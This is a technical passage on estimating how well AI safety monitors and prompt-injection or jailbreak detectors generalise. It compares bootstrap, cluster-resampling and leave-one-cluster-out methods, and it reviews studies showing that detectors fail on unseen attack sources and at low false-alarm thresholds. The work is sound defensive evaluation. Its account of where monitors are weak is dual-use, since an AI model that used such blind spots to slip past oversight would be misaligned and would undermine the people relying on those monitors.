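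*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* tested directly for recognition in classifiers that diagnosed children from recordings of their movements. When the researchers split the recordings at random and trained classifiers to identify the child instead, the classifiers were right every time. The researchers then shuffled the diagnoses between children, giving all of a child's recordings the same new label. The new labels were unrelated to movement, so a classifier could beat chance only by recognising children. The results confirmed that recognition was inflating the scores.

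A team can run the same checks on its monitor's features. It can train a classifier to name the template whatever the labels are. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, which applies the shuffling test to Parkinson's disease, notes that the test doesn't work directly when one subject has several different labels. A template with both harmful and harmless transcripts has the same problem.

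Recognition is easiest when there are few groups to tell apart. In simulations by Saeb and colleagues, the gap in error between splitting by record and splitting by subject was largest with few subjects and shrank as the number rose to 32. With few subjects, larger differences between them sharply raised the error when splitting by subject, but not when splitting by record.

### How often a resample omits a family

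A bootstrap can penalise recognition only when a family is missing from the resample. If a family has $m$ of the $n$ items, a single draw misses it with probability $1 - m/n$, so an item-level resample omits the whole family with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-m}.$$

With 1,000 items, the chance that a resample misses a family entirely is 37% for a family of one, 14% for a family of two and 0.7% for a family of five. For the team's 40 families of 25, the chance that any family is missing from any of 500 resamples is about one in five million. Every refitted monitor has therefore been trained on items from every family it is scored on.

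A cluster resample omits a given family with probability $(1 - 1/K)^K$, where $K$ is the number of families. For 40 families this is 36.3%, regardless of how many transcripts each family contains.

### A monitor that knows only the families

Suppose the transcripts' harm scores have a total variance of 1, with 0.3 between families and 0.7 within them. The monitor predicts the family's average score for a template it knows and the overall average for any other template. Medical models can work similarly. *A framework for developing, implementing, and evaluating clinical prediction models* (Debray, Moons and colleagues, 2013) describes models with a separate baseline risk for each study in the data and an average baseline for populations whose own risk is unknown.

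The expected errors follow from the variances. (These are calculations, not experimental results.)

1. **Apparent error.** Each family average comes from the same 25 scores it predicts, so it lies closer to them than the family's long-run level does. The squared error is 0.7 × 24/25 = 0.672.
2. **New items from known families.** The average is now slightly off for the new scores, and the error is 0.7 × (1 + 1/25) = 0.728. The optimism is 0.056.
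3. **New families.** The new scores have variance 1, and the overall average has variance 0.3/40 + 0.7/1000 = 0.008. The error is 1.008 and the optimism is 0.336.

An item-level resample contains about 25 draws from every family. The refitted monitor's error averages 0.645 on the resample and 0.700 on the original data, so the estimated optimism is 0.055. This estimate is almost exactly right for new items from the known families, but it is only a sixth of the optimism for new families.

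In a cluster resample, each drawn family arrives complete, and extra copies don't change its average. The error on the resample is therefore 0.672. When the team scores the refitted monitor on the original data, 63.7% of the families were in the resample, and their error is again 0.672. The other 36.3% get the overall average of the resample. Their error has two parts:

- The scores vary around their own family's average, which contributes 0.672.
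- The family's average differs from the overall average. Family averages have variance 0.3 + 0.7/25 = 0.328, and the uncertainty in the resample's overall average adds 5% to that, which gives 0.344.

The error on an omitted family is therefore 1.016. Over all 40 families, the average is 0.637 × 0.672 + 0.363 × 1.016 = 0.797, and the estimated optimism is 0.797 − 0.672 = 0.125.

The true optimism is 0.336, and the cluster bootstrap estimate is little more than a third of that. The monitor explains none of the variance in harm scores on new templates, but the corrected error of 0.797 implies that it explains a fifth.

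### Why the cluster bootstrap falls short

The refitted monitor does equally well on a family it has learned whether the team scores it on the resample or on the original data. The problem shows up only in the omitted families, which are about 37% of the total. For a monitor that relies entirely on recognition, the correction is therefore about 37% of what it should be, and more resamples will not change that.

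The same thing happens with single items when a rule memorises them. Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new item the label of the most similar item in the data. Its apparent error is zero because every item is its own nearest neighbour. In two of their experiments the labels were unrelated to the features, so the true error was 50%. The estimates from the bootstrap optimism correction were 17% and 18%, about 35% of the true error.

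In another of their experiments, the features did carry some information, and the true error averaged 41.8%. The bootstrap estimate averaged 15.0%, with a standard deviation across data sets of 3.7 percentage points. Leave-one-out cross-validation averaged 41.9%, with a standard deviation of 13.3 points. A team that chose the more stable method would have chosen the bootstrap, despite its much larger bias.

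Random forests can memorise too. *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers* reports a forest with an apparent AUC of 1.000 and an estimated optimism of 0.011, giving a corrected AUC of 0.989. Repeated cross-validation gave 0.950. The study warns against relying on the corrected figure and treats its held-out test set as the main evidence. Using AUC probably makes the bootstrap underestimate optimism even more, because a patient left out of a bootstrap sample is mostly compared with patients whose labels the forest has memorised and whose scores are extreme.

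Those patients were not clustered, but Coley and colleagues' suicide model showed a similar gap even though their bootstrap resampled whole people. They also fitted a forest to half of the people, and its AUC on the other half was 0.85, compared with the bootstrap-corrected 0.88 for the full model. The 95% intervals overlap slightly, so that comparison alone would be weak evidence, but both forests scored even lower on later visits.

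### The .632 and .632+ estimators

One remedy is the out-of-bag approach described earlier, which scores each refitted monitor only on the families missing from its resample. In the example this gives an error of 1.016 and an optimism of 0.344, close to the true 0.336.

The small excess arises because a resample contains fewer distinct families than the original data. Efron (1983) calculated that scoring omitted items gives about the same result as fitting to half the data and testing on the other half. This is consistent with the example, where a monitor fitted to 20 families would have an expected error of 1 + 0.328/20 = 1.016. Going from 20 families to 40 hardly improves this monitor, but if a monitor learns something general from each new template, the omitted-family score could be much too pessimistic.

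Efron designed the .632 estimator to remove this pessimism by mixing in some of the apparent performance:

$$\theta_{.632} = 0.368\,\theta_{app} + 0.632\,\theta_{out},$$

where $\theta_{out}$ is the performance on omitted items or, for clustered data, omitted families. The reasoning is that the apparent error comes from items at zero distance from the data used for fitting, while omitted items are farther away than new items would be. Efron and Tibshirani call the argument "really quite rough". In the example, the estimator gives 0.368 × 0.672 + 0.632 × 1.016 = 0.890, so the estimated optimism is 0.218.

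The mixture fails when the apparent error is meaningless. For the nearest-neighbour classifier with random labels, it gives 0.632 × 50% = 31.6%. Efron and Tibshirani's .632+ estimator therefore shifts weight to the omitted items as overfitting increases. It measures overfitting against $\gamma$, the error the rule would have if its predictions were unrelated to the labels, which the analyst estimates by pairing every prediction with every label. The weight $w$ on $\theta_{out}$ replaces 0.632:

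$$R = \frac{\theta_{out} - \theta_{app}}{\gamma - \theta_{app}}, \qquad w = \frac{0.632}{1 - 0.368R}.$$

The weight rises from 0.632 when there is no overfitting ($R = 0$) to 1 when performance on the omitted items is no better than $\gamma$ ($R = 1$).

For the family-average monitor, $\gamma$ is 1.312, the variance of the scores (0.992) plus the variance of the predictions (0.320). This makes $R$ = 0.344/0.640 = 0.54 and $w$ = 0.79. The estimated error is 0.943 and the estimated optimism is 0.271, which is closer to the true value than 0.218 but still too low.

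The .632+ estimate is too low here because the monitor predicts the overall average for unfamiliar families. The value of 1.312 is the error from giving transcripts the averages of the wrong families. The monitor does not make that mistake, so its error on omitted families is only 1.016. The formula counts this as moderate overfitting, although the monitor has learned nothing useful about new families.

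A monitor might instead match each unfamiliar template to the most similar known one and predict that family's average. If the similarity is unrelated to harm, the monitor's error on new families is 1.328 and its optimism is 0.656. The cluster bootstrap would estimate the optimism as 0.24, and .632+ would estimate it as about 0.65. This monitor behaves like the nearest-neighbour classifier that revealed the weakness of the .632 estimator.

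The published evidence on .632+ mostly concerns independent observations. In *Assessment of predictive performance in incomplete data* (2016), Wahl, Boulesteix and colleagues found it reliable in simulations with 100 to 1,000 observations and up to 20 predictors in the basic models. Iba and colleagues found .632+ less biased than Harrell's correction in small samples, but sometimes noisier. With eight predictors, three to five events per variable and a penalised model, its typical error in AUC was 0.07 to 0.10, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for the other bootstrap methods. They attribute some of the noise to choosing the penalty by ten-fold cross-validation, which is unstable in small samples.

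### Leave-one-cluster-out validation

The team can avoid choosing weights by fitting the monitor to 39 families, scoring it on the remaining one and repeating this for every family. In the example, the expected error is 1 + 0.328/39 = 1.0084, against a true value of 1.0082. The team never scores a monitor on a family used to fit it, and each fit uses only one family fewer than the deployed monitor's.

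Medical researchers call this internal–external cross-validation. Debray and colleagues took it from work by Royston and others on survival models. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* (de Jong, Moons and colleagues, 2021) describes it as cross-validation with non-random held-out samples. If patients are interchangeable between clusters, it estimates the same thing as ordinary cross-validation. Once the results are satisfactory, the researcher fits the final model to all the clusters. Collins and colleagues prefer this method to setting aside some centres as a test set, because the model then uses all the data.

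In *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*, Takada, Nijman and colleagues (2021) applied the method to 871,687 people from 225 general practices in England. They compared eight models of heart failure risk, with 4 to 66 coefficients, leaving out one practice at a time. They then combined the 225 results in a random-effects meta-analysis, which separates real differences between practices from sampling noise.

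| Model | Average C-statistic | 95% prediction interval for a new practice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 coefficients | 0.792 | 0.741 to 0.835 |
| 8 coefficients | 0.808 | 0.756 to 0.852 |
| 66 coefficients | 0.806 | 0.744 to 0.856 |

All three are ordinary models without a penalty. For the 8-coefficient model, the confidence interval for the average was only 0.804 to 0.812, so nearly all the uncertainty about a new practice came from differences between practices. The model's predicted risks were less dependable than its ranking. The ratio of observed to expected cases after five years averaged 0.95, but the prediction interval for a new practice ran from 0.64 to 1.41. A monitor could likewise rank transcripts from a new template well but raise far too many alarms at the chosen threshold.

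Takada and colleagues also compared leaving out clusters with the bootstrap, using 16,280 stroke patients from 14 countries. The bootstrap showed that models with more predictors discriminated better, but leaving out clusters showed that adding predictors also made discrimination vary more between clusters, which a single corrected score cannot show.

The general practices had a median of 197 heart-failure cases each, enough to compute a C-statistic per practice. A family of 25 transcripts is too small for a reliable AUC, and the AUC can't be computed at all for a family with only one label. Pooling the held-out scores of all 40 families into one AUC avoids both problems but can make the AUC far too low. Suppose 20 templates are entirely harmful and 20 entirely harmless, and the monitor scores each new template by the fraction of the other templates that are harmful. A held-out harmful template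 gets 19/39 and a harmless one gets 20/39. Every harmful transcript then ranks below every harmless one, so the pooled AUC is 0, although the monitor is only guessing and should get 0.5. The team can avoid this by holding out one harmful and one harmless template together and comparing transcripts only within that pair. Both templates then get 19/38, and the AUC is 0.5.

Keeping a single transcript from each template would also remove the clustering, but it wastes data. In a study of glaucoma diagnosis, *Estimating error rates in the classification of paired organs*, Brenning and Lausen (2008) found that cross-validation gave biased error rates when it ignored the pairing of eyes. Keeping both eyes of a patient together removed the bias, and the estimate varied considerably less than when they used one random eye per patient. Training on both eyes also reduced the classifiers' errors by as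 much as adding a third to a half more patients.

Leaving out one prompt family at a time is not enough if all the families share an origin. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of heart-disease models, warns that leaving out centres doesn't guarantee good performance in kinds of settings missing from the data. If the data include larger groups, researchers can leave those out instead. *Developing clinical prediction models* gives the example of HIV models built on data from Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi, with one country held out at a time. Researchers with data from several red teams could similarly hold out one red team at a time.

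### When the bootstrap is still worth using

The cluster bootstrap works much better for a monitor that cannot recognise families. Suppose the team replaces the family-average monitor with the very simple one from earlier, which gives every transcript the overall average. With the same data, the expected estimates of optimism on new families are:

| Method | Family-average monitor | Overall-average monitor |
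|---|---|---|
| True optimism | 0.336 | 0.016 |
| Item-level bootstrap | 0.055 | 0.002 |
| Cluster bootstrap | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| .632 on families | 0.218 | 0.016 |
| .632+ on families | 0.271 | 0.016 |
| Omitted families only | 0.344 | 0.025 |
| Leave-one-cluster-out | 0.336 | 0.017 |

For the simple monitor, the cluster bootstrap is accurate, but scoring only omitted families overstates the optimism by half. In the heart-attack data that Iba and colleagues analysed, the .632 and .632+ bootstrap estimates of AUC for an ordinary logistic regression with 17 predictors were within 0.001 of Harrell's.

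The bootstrap can also be less noisy than cross-validation. In 24 experiments by Efron and Tibshirani, the bootstrap score on omitted items had a median standard deviation 0.79 times that of leave-one-out cross-validation, which they equate to having 60% more training data. Repeating cross-validation with different random splits gives part of this gain. In the nearest-neighbour experiment with informative features, the standard deviation was 13.3 points for leave-one-out cross-validation, 12.2 for five-fold cross-validation averaged over ten random splits, and 10.5 for the bootstrap on omitted items.

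These experiments measured classification error, which jumps when a prediction switches labels. Averaging over resamples smooths out the jumps. Efron and Tibshirani expected little difference for squared error, and there is none in the family-average example. The leave-one-cluster-out and omitted-family estimates of optimism are both fixed multiples of the variance of the 40 family averages, so they have the same relative noise. If the family averages are normally distributed, each estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.08.

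Like leave-one-cluster-out validation, the bootstrap lets the team deploy a monitor fitted to all 1,000 transcripts. Leave-one-cluster-out needs 40 refits rather than several hundred, but a team that has already run the cluster bootstrap can compare the omitted-family score with the ordinary correction as a rough test of whether the monitor recognises prompt families. For squared error, the optimism estimated from the omitted families should be about 1.5 times the cluster bootstrap estimate when the monitor is a linear regression with few weights. The ratio is about 2.75 for a monitor that relies entirely on recognising families. If the team's ratio is well above 1.5, it should report the leave-one-cluster-out score instead of the bootstrap-corrected score.

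## What studies of attack detectors show

Studies of real attack detectors show that a detector can score almost perfectly when prompts are split at random and still do much worse on prompts from a new source. The researchers measured this with cross-validation and held-out data, so we can only infer what an optimism bootstrap would have estimated.

### Leaving out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets and trained linear probes to detect the malicious ones. Fomin merged two datasets that share a system prompt, so most results are for 17 datasets. The probes are penalised logistic regressions, and those for the language model Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 inputs.

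On that model, random five-fold cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996, and test sets from six of the same datasets gave 0.997. When Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time, the AUC fell to 0.912, 8.4 points below the random cross-validation result. (A point is 0.01 of AUC or one percentage point of accuracy.) On three other models, the gap ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. For those models, Fomin chose the layer that did best on the left-out datasets, so the true gaps may be slightly larger.

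The loss was very uneven across the six datasets that have their own test sets:

| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy, same-source test | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | mixed | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | all malicious | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | mixed | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | all benign | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | mixed | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
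| safeguard | mixed | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different prompts from each dataset, and the deepset test set has only 116 prompts, so the individual gaps are approximate. The accuracy losses also depend on the language model. In one left-out dataset, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

The probes could easily have identified which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier that Fomin trained to do this was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the main probe. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any one prompt. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one label, so identifying the dataset is enough to label their prompts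 correctly.

Fomin therefore checked whether the gap persists in datasets with both labels. The weighted average gap over five of them was 12.5 points. This seems to be a gap in accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with the 8.4 points of AUC. Including a sixth dataset, BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, raised the average to 41.1 points. The main probe can't have produced that average, because its accuracy on BIPIA was 63.1%, which limits its gap there to 36.9 points. Fomin probably ran this check on another version of the probe. The 12.5 is still plausible, because the four mixed datasets in the table have an average gap of 11.8 points.

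Holding out a whole dataset can still leave similar datasets in the training data. When Fomin held out entire categories of attack instead, the AUC fell by another 2.8 points. Accuracy on directly harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the two datasets in that category are similar and holding out only one had left the other in the training data.

### From the gap to the bootstrap

The conclusion that the item-level bootstrap would have missed Fomin's gap and that resampling whole datasets would have found it depends on six claims, some sounder than others.

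1. *Random cross-validation has the same flaw as the item-level bootstrap.* This is true. Both score the probe on datasets it has already learned from. Random cross-validation fits each probe to about 80% of every dataset. An item-level resample would practically never omit a dataset, since the smallest has 400 prompts.
2. *The item-level bootstrap would give an AUC close to 0.996.* This is very likely, although Fomin did not compute it. The apparent AUC cannot exceed 1, and the probe scores 0.996 on new prompts from known datasets, so there is almost no optimism of that kind to find. The data also contain about 12 malicious prompts per input.
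3. *The AUC on new datasets is 0.912.* This is only roughly right. The 17 datasets are not a random sample of what attackers will send, and Fomin warns that if they share methods, the real loss will be larger. About 10% of the prompts have exact copies in other datasets, all of them benign, which makes the left-out datasets a little too easy. On the other hand, the 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately fitted probes, which may not share a scale, and this could make it too low. Pooling is unlikely to explain the whole loss, because the AUC within a single left-out dataset was as low as 0.655.
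4. *The probe does worse on new datasets because it relied on recognising the old ones.* Fomin's results do not establish this. Removing 14 features that looked like dataset shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard methods for reducing a classifier's dependence on its sources changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The datasets also cover different kinds of attack, and a probe can fail on an unfamiliar kind without having memorised anything.
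5. *Prompt families behave like datasets.* This is doubtful. Two templates by the same red team usually have much more in common than two datasets from different organisations.
6. *Resampling whole datasets would find the missing optimism.* This is probably false, because only omitted datasets would lower a refitted probe's score, and each of the 17 would be missing from just 36% of resamples. If the loss is proportional, the cluster bootstrap would find about 3 of the 8.4 points and give a corrected AUC of about 0.97.

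If the goal is to estimate performance on new datasets, the whole gap counts as optimism, whatever its cause. Fomin's study is therefore good evidence against using the item-level bootstrap for that purpose. It is much weaker evidence about new templates from a known source, and it provides no evidence that the cluster bootstrap would fix the problem.

### New templates or new kinds of attack

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) compared the effects of new templates and new attack types. Akhi fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small language model often used for classification, to detect instructions that try to hijack an AI application. The prompts were synthetic, and many came from shared templates. The detector was 100% accurate with a random split. It was 75.5% accurate on a test set where most of the attacks belonged to three types missing from the training data. Labeling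 every prompt in that set malicious would have been 66.0% accurate.

Akhi then added 24 examples of two missing types to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining attacks of those types, together with the benign prompts, rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Once the training data included those types, new templates did not lower accuracy, which was 97.6% on attacks that shared no template parts with the 24 examples and 97.2% on attacks that shared some.

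A further test by Akhi gives a reason for caution about this result, even for a team that has several templates for each kind of attack. The missing types use unusual formats, and Akhi wrote harmless prompts in similar formats. For one of the two types, the detector correctly passed 92.0% of these harmless prompts before it was trained on the 24 examples, and 9.3% afterwards. It had learned to treat the format as a sign of attack, because no harmless prompt in its training data had a similar format. The test that produced the 97.6% figure could not detect this error, because every harmless prompt in it had an ordinary format. Leaving out families will miss this kind of error whenever the data contain no harmless examples in the attackers' style.

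The same problem makes near-perfect results hard to interpret. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a detector that caught 99.98% of attacks on average, with no false alarms, when each of four attack families was left out in turn. A detector can evidently do very well on families it has not seen, although four families are very few. The benign test prompts came from the same pool as the benign training prompts, so the false-alarm rate was measured only on a known source.

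Leaving out an attack family also tests different things depending on which parts of the detector the developer fitted. *Escalate or Close* (2026) leaves out families of web attacks. Some of its detectors learn from labelled attacks, and others are existing language models. For an existing model, the developer fits only an adjustment that preserves the order of its scores and an alarm threshold based on harmless traffic, so the choice of left-out family doesn't affect whether the model raises an alarm. The model's original training data may still have included that family, and the provider doesn't fully document what the data contained.

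### A detector that scored higher on new sources

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared a random split with a split by source, which used four sources of jailbreak prompts for training and five others for testing. One detector had a higher F1 on the new sources than on the random split. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

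| Detector | F1, random split | F1, new sources |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.960 | 0.114 |
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 0.968 | 0.412 |
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 0.974 | 0.795 |
| Mamba-130M, fine-tuned | 0.960 | 0.981 |
| Calling every prompt malicious | 0.697 | 0.985 |

The forest and the boosted trees, which used counts of words and characters, failed badly on new sources. The accuracy of Mamba-130M, a small language model, fell from about 96% on the random split to 78% on new sources when averaged equally over the malicious and harmless classes. It passed only 58 of the 100 harmless prompts from new sources, compared with about 96% of those in the random split. Its overall score was higher on new sources, but 97% of those prompts are malicious, so a detector that flags everything would score even higher.

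Mamba-130M may also have been trained on data from the test sources. Majhi and colleagues used one saved version of it for every test, and their description of its training does not exclude the five test sources. This could have raised its score substantially, since Gemma-2-2B's F1 on the same test prompts rose from 0.795 to 0.997 when they trained it on the random split, which includes all nine sources. That split puts about 70% of each source into the training data, so many of those test prompts had probably been used for training.

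They had also picked the version of Mamba-130M by its average score on the test sets. They found that picking by test scores instead of validation data raised F1 by at most 0.019 on any of six tasks. This optimism from selection was much smaller than the effect of changing the sources.

### A new agent

Clusters other than prompt families also matter. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 sessions in which an AI agent used software tools, some of them under attack. They tested ten detectors, holding out each of seven attack families in turn. They also held out the benign sessions from the same hosts, which the prompt-leakage study did not do. On the held-out families, XGBoost, another method based on boosted trees, had an AUC of 0.850, and TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, had 0.874.

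King and colleagues then scored the detectors on 592 sessions from a different agent, using attack families from the detectors' training data. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.842, but TabPFN's AUC fell to 0.662. Both figures are noisy, with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.17. The researchers traced TabPFN's drop to one feature, a count of temporary files. The first agent's software wrote these files in every session, but the second agent's sessions often had none. Resampling the original sessions could not have revealed the problem, because they all came from the same agent.

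### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

AUC can hide large differences between families in the share of attacks a monitor catches at a set threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals, using four open chat models from 2023 and 2024 and twelve families of jailbreak prompts. They set the thresholds on harmless prompts from real users. With a target of 1% false alarms, no detector caught more than 41.6% of the attacks, averaged over families, although the average AUC was as high as 0.962. With a target of 5%, 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model caught less than 20% of the attacks from at least one sizeable family, despite an AUC of 0.85 or more on that family.

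One family of 500 prompts, all variations on a single request, shows why. MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, had an AUC of 0.942 for this family on Llama-2. It caught 11.4% of the family when the false-alarm rate was 5.4%, and all of it when the rate was 7.6%. The prompts get such similar scores that a small change in the threshold affects nearly all of them, so the 500 prompts give little more information about the detection rate than one prompt would.

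Refitting can have the same effect. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only MTK's reference prompts and kept the test prompts fixed, MTK caught between 0 and 100% of this family on another model, depending on the draw. A bootstrap that resamples test prompts without refitting the detector cannot capture this variation. Tehabsim and colleagues caution that their own bootstrap intervals cover only uncertainty within the observed families, not uncertainty about unseen jailbreak strategies.

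They also found that the random seeds in MTK's public release gave suspiciously good results. Among 50 runs, the released seed had the highest average AUC on three of the language models and the second highest on the fourth. They draw no conclusion about why. If someone chose the seeds by their scores, those scores include the same kind of optimism that comes from picking the best of ten graders.

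### A direct test

Safety researchers already use most of the methods needed for a direct test. King and colleagues resample whole groups of sessions, as Nadaf and *SameFact* do with prompts, but only to get error bars or check their conclusions. Fomin and Akhi refit their detectors with groups left out, but do not bootstrap the refits. No published study appears to compare bootstrap estimates of a safety monitor's optimism with its measured performance on new prompt families, although the literature is growing quickly and one may exist.

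Such a study would need enough families for most of them to serve as the truth. With 400 families of at least 150 prompts each, about half of them harmful, it could work like this:

1. Draw 10, 20, 40 or 80 families at random, and take 10, 25 or 100 prompts from each.
2. Fit a monitor to these prompts and record its apparent performance.
3. Score the monitor on all the families not drawn, to get its true optimism on new families, and on unused prompts from the drawn families, to get its optimism on known ones.
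4. Estimate the optimism from the drawn prompts alone, using the item-level bootstrap, the cluster bootstrap, the .632+ estimator on clusters and leave-one-cluster-out validation.
5. Repeat this 200 times for each combination of family number and size, and compare the estimates with the truth.

The researchers would run all of this for several monitors, such as a logistic regression with 20 features, a penalised probe with 4,096 inputs and a random forest. A monitor's flexibility probably matters in practice. In Fomin's data, a small neural network had an AUC of 0.841 on left-out datasets, compared with 0.912 for logistic regression on the same activations.

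The comparison should cover the average error of each method and its typical error in a single data set. Leave-one-cluster-out validation could be right on average but so noisy with ten families that a biased bootstrap would usually come closer to the true value. If a method's error varies between repetitions with a standard deviation of 0.04, 200 repetitions would estimate its average error with a standard error of about 0.003.

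The earlier calculations suggest that the cluster bootstrap should come close to the true value for the 20-feature monitor. They also suggest that, for the probe and the forest, the item-level bootstrap should miss nearly all the optimism on new families, and the cluster bootstrap should miss much of it. If the item-level bootstrap turned out to be accurate for the probe too, recognising families would matter far less in practice than in theory, and teams could use the simpler method. A second version of the test, in which all items in a family share one label, would show how much worse the estimates become when recognising a family reveals the answer.

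The computation is manageable. With 100 resamples for each bootstrap, one monitor would need about 570,000 fits if the .632+ estimator reuses the refits from the cluster bootstrap. A monitor that fits in a hundredth of a second would need about an hour and a half. A probe that takes one second to fit would need about 160 hours on a single processor, but the repetitions can run in parallel.

An easier first step would be to run both bootstraps on the 17 datasets using Fomin's public code. This would replace the rough estimate of 3 points with a measurement, although 17 datasets are too few to set most of them aside and treat those as the truth. The analyst would have to extract the activations again because Fomin did not release them. Fomin reports that each fit takes minutes. At five minutes per fit, 100 resamples of each kind would take about 17 hours.

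## Few clusters, crossed groupings and confidence intervals

The team's data contain 40 prompt families, but many evaluations involve only five red teams or three language models. If the team wants its score to apply to other red teams or models, the number of red teams or models matters far more than the number of transcripts.

### Three or five clusters

The cluster bootstrap will run on three models, but it can produce only 10 different resamples. In general, $K$ clusters give $\binom{2K-1}{K}$ different resamples, because the order of the draws doesn't matter. With three models, one resample in nine, on average, consists of a single model drawn three times. Drawing 5,000 resamples instead of 500 repeats the same ten results more often.

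With so few clusters, resamples also lack a whole class more often. If one of five red teams wrote all the harmless transcripts, 33% of resamples contain none of them. Stratifying would put that team's harmless transcripts into every resample, as if every future evaluation would use them.

Even when every resample is usable, three or five clusters provide little information about how much clusters differ in general. The calculations in the table assume equal-sized clusters with normally distributed averages. The last column gives the coverage of a nominal 95% interval, which is how often the interval would contain the true average if the study were repeated many times. The interval extends 1.96 bootstrap standard errors on each side of the mean.

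| Clusters | Different resamples | True standard deviation between cluster averages, relative to the estimate (95% interval) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 75% |
| 5 | 126 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 85% |
| 10 | 92,378 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 90% |
| 40 | about 5 × 10²² | 0.82 to 1.3 | 94% |

Coverage is low because the bootstrap variance is too small by a factor of $(K-1)/K$ and the multiplier 1.96 doesn't account for uncertainty in the standard error. For five clusters, multiplying the bootstrap standard error by $\sqrt{5/4}$ and using 2.78 instead of 1.96 fixes both problems if the cluster averages are close to normal, though five averages are too few to check that.

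### How many clusters are enough

A common rule of thumb is to use at least 50 clusters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, traces this rule to the guide by Cameron and Miller. It adds that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

However, 50 clusters may not be enough. Cameron and Miller (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that the "few clusters" problem can occur even with many clusters. MacKinnon (2025), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, says we cannot know when the number is large enough, because other features of the model and the sample matter too. For example, 50 prompt families can behave like five if five of them supply most of the transcripts. The figure of 50 also comes from work on standard errors and tests in regression, and there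 seems to be no similar number for the optimism correction.

### Intervals for clustered questions

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well confidence intervals work on small language-model benchmarks. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean. They simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each size, they drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy and generated 200 data sets per value, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

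In the clustered version, a model has an overall accuracy $\theta$ and a separate accuracy $\theta_t$ for each cluster $t$:

$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1,1), \quad d \sim \mathrm{Gamma}(1,1), \quad \theta_t \sim \mathrm{Beta}\bigl(d\theta,\, d(1-\theta)\bigr).$$

All values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The smaller $d$ is, the more the clusters differ. The intraclass correlation in this model is $1/(1+d)$, which averages about 0.6 over the distribution of $d$.

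In small data sets, neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave intervals with the right coverage. Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so clustering was not the only problem. With clustered questions, only a Bayesian hierarchical model had the right coverage at every size. It draws 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from the distributions above and weights each pair by the likelihood, given that pair, of the observed number of correct answers in each cluster. The middle 95% of the weighted values of $\theta$ form the interval. The slowest calculation took about 200 milliseconds.

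The success of the Bayesian method is less impressive than it looks, because the analysis assumed the same distributions that generated the data, which guarantees correct average coverage apart from numerical error. Coverage stayed close to nominal when Bowyer and colleagues tried other true values of $\theta$, including fixed accuracies of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, but they still drew $d$ from the distribution that the analysis assumed. With few clusters, the data provide little information about $d$, so a wrong assumption about it could matter a great deal. An average ICC of 0.6 is higher than any value estimated earlier for real benchmarks.

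A team could use this model for a monitor's detection rate at a fixed threshold, on families not used for fitting. The model does not handle AUC or correct for optimism.

### What a team can still claim

Suppose the team has transcripts from five red teams and fits a monitor five times, leaving out one red team each time. The AUCs on the left-out teams are 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.73 (invented figures). Their average is 0.86, and with the multiplier of 2.78, the 95% interval runs from 0.76 to 0.96.

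The five separate scores are more informative than that interval because they show that the monitor did much worse on one red team. Someone can then read that team's transcripts to find out why. Reporting how far the average depends on any one team also helps. The average would be 0.89 without the lowest-scoring team and 0.84 without the highest-scoring one.

If the next red team is a random draw from the same population as the five, each of the six teams is equally likely to be the hardest for the monitor. Without assuming a normal distribution, the chance that the next team's AUC falls below 0.73, the lowest of the five, is therefore about one in six. The figure is approximate because the deployed monitor learns from five teams, while each tested monitor learned from four. The evaluation would need 19 red teams to reduce the chance of a new lowest AUC to 5%.

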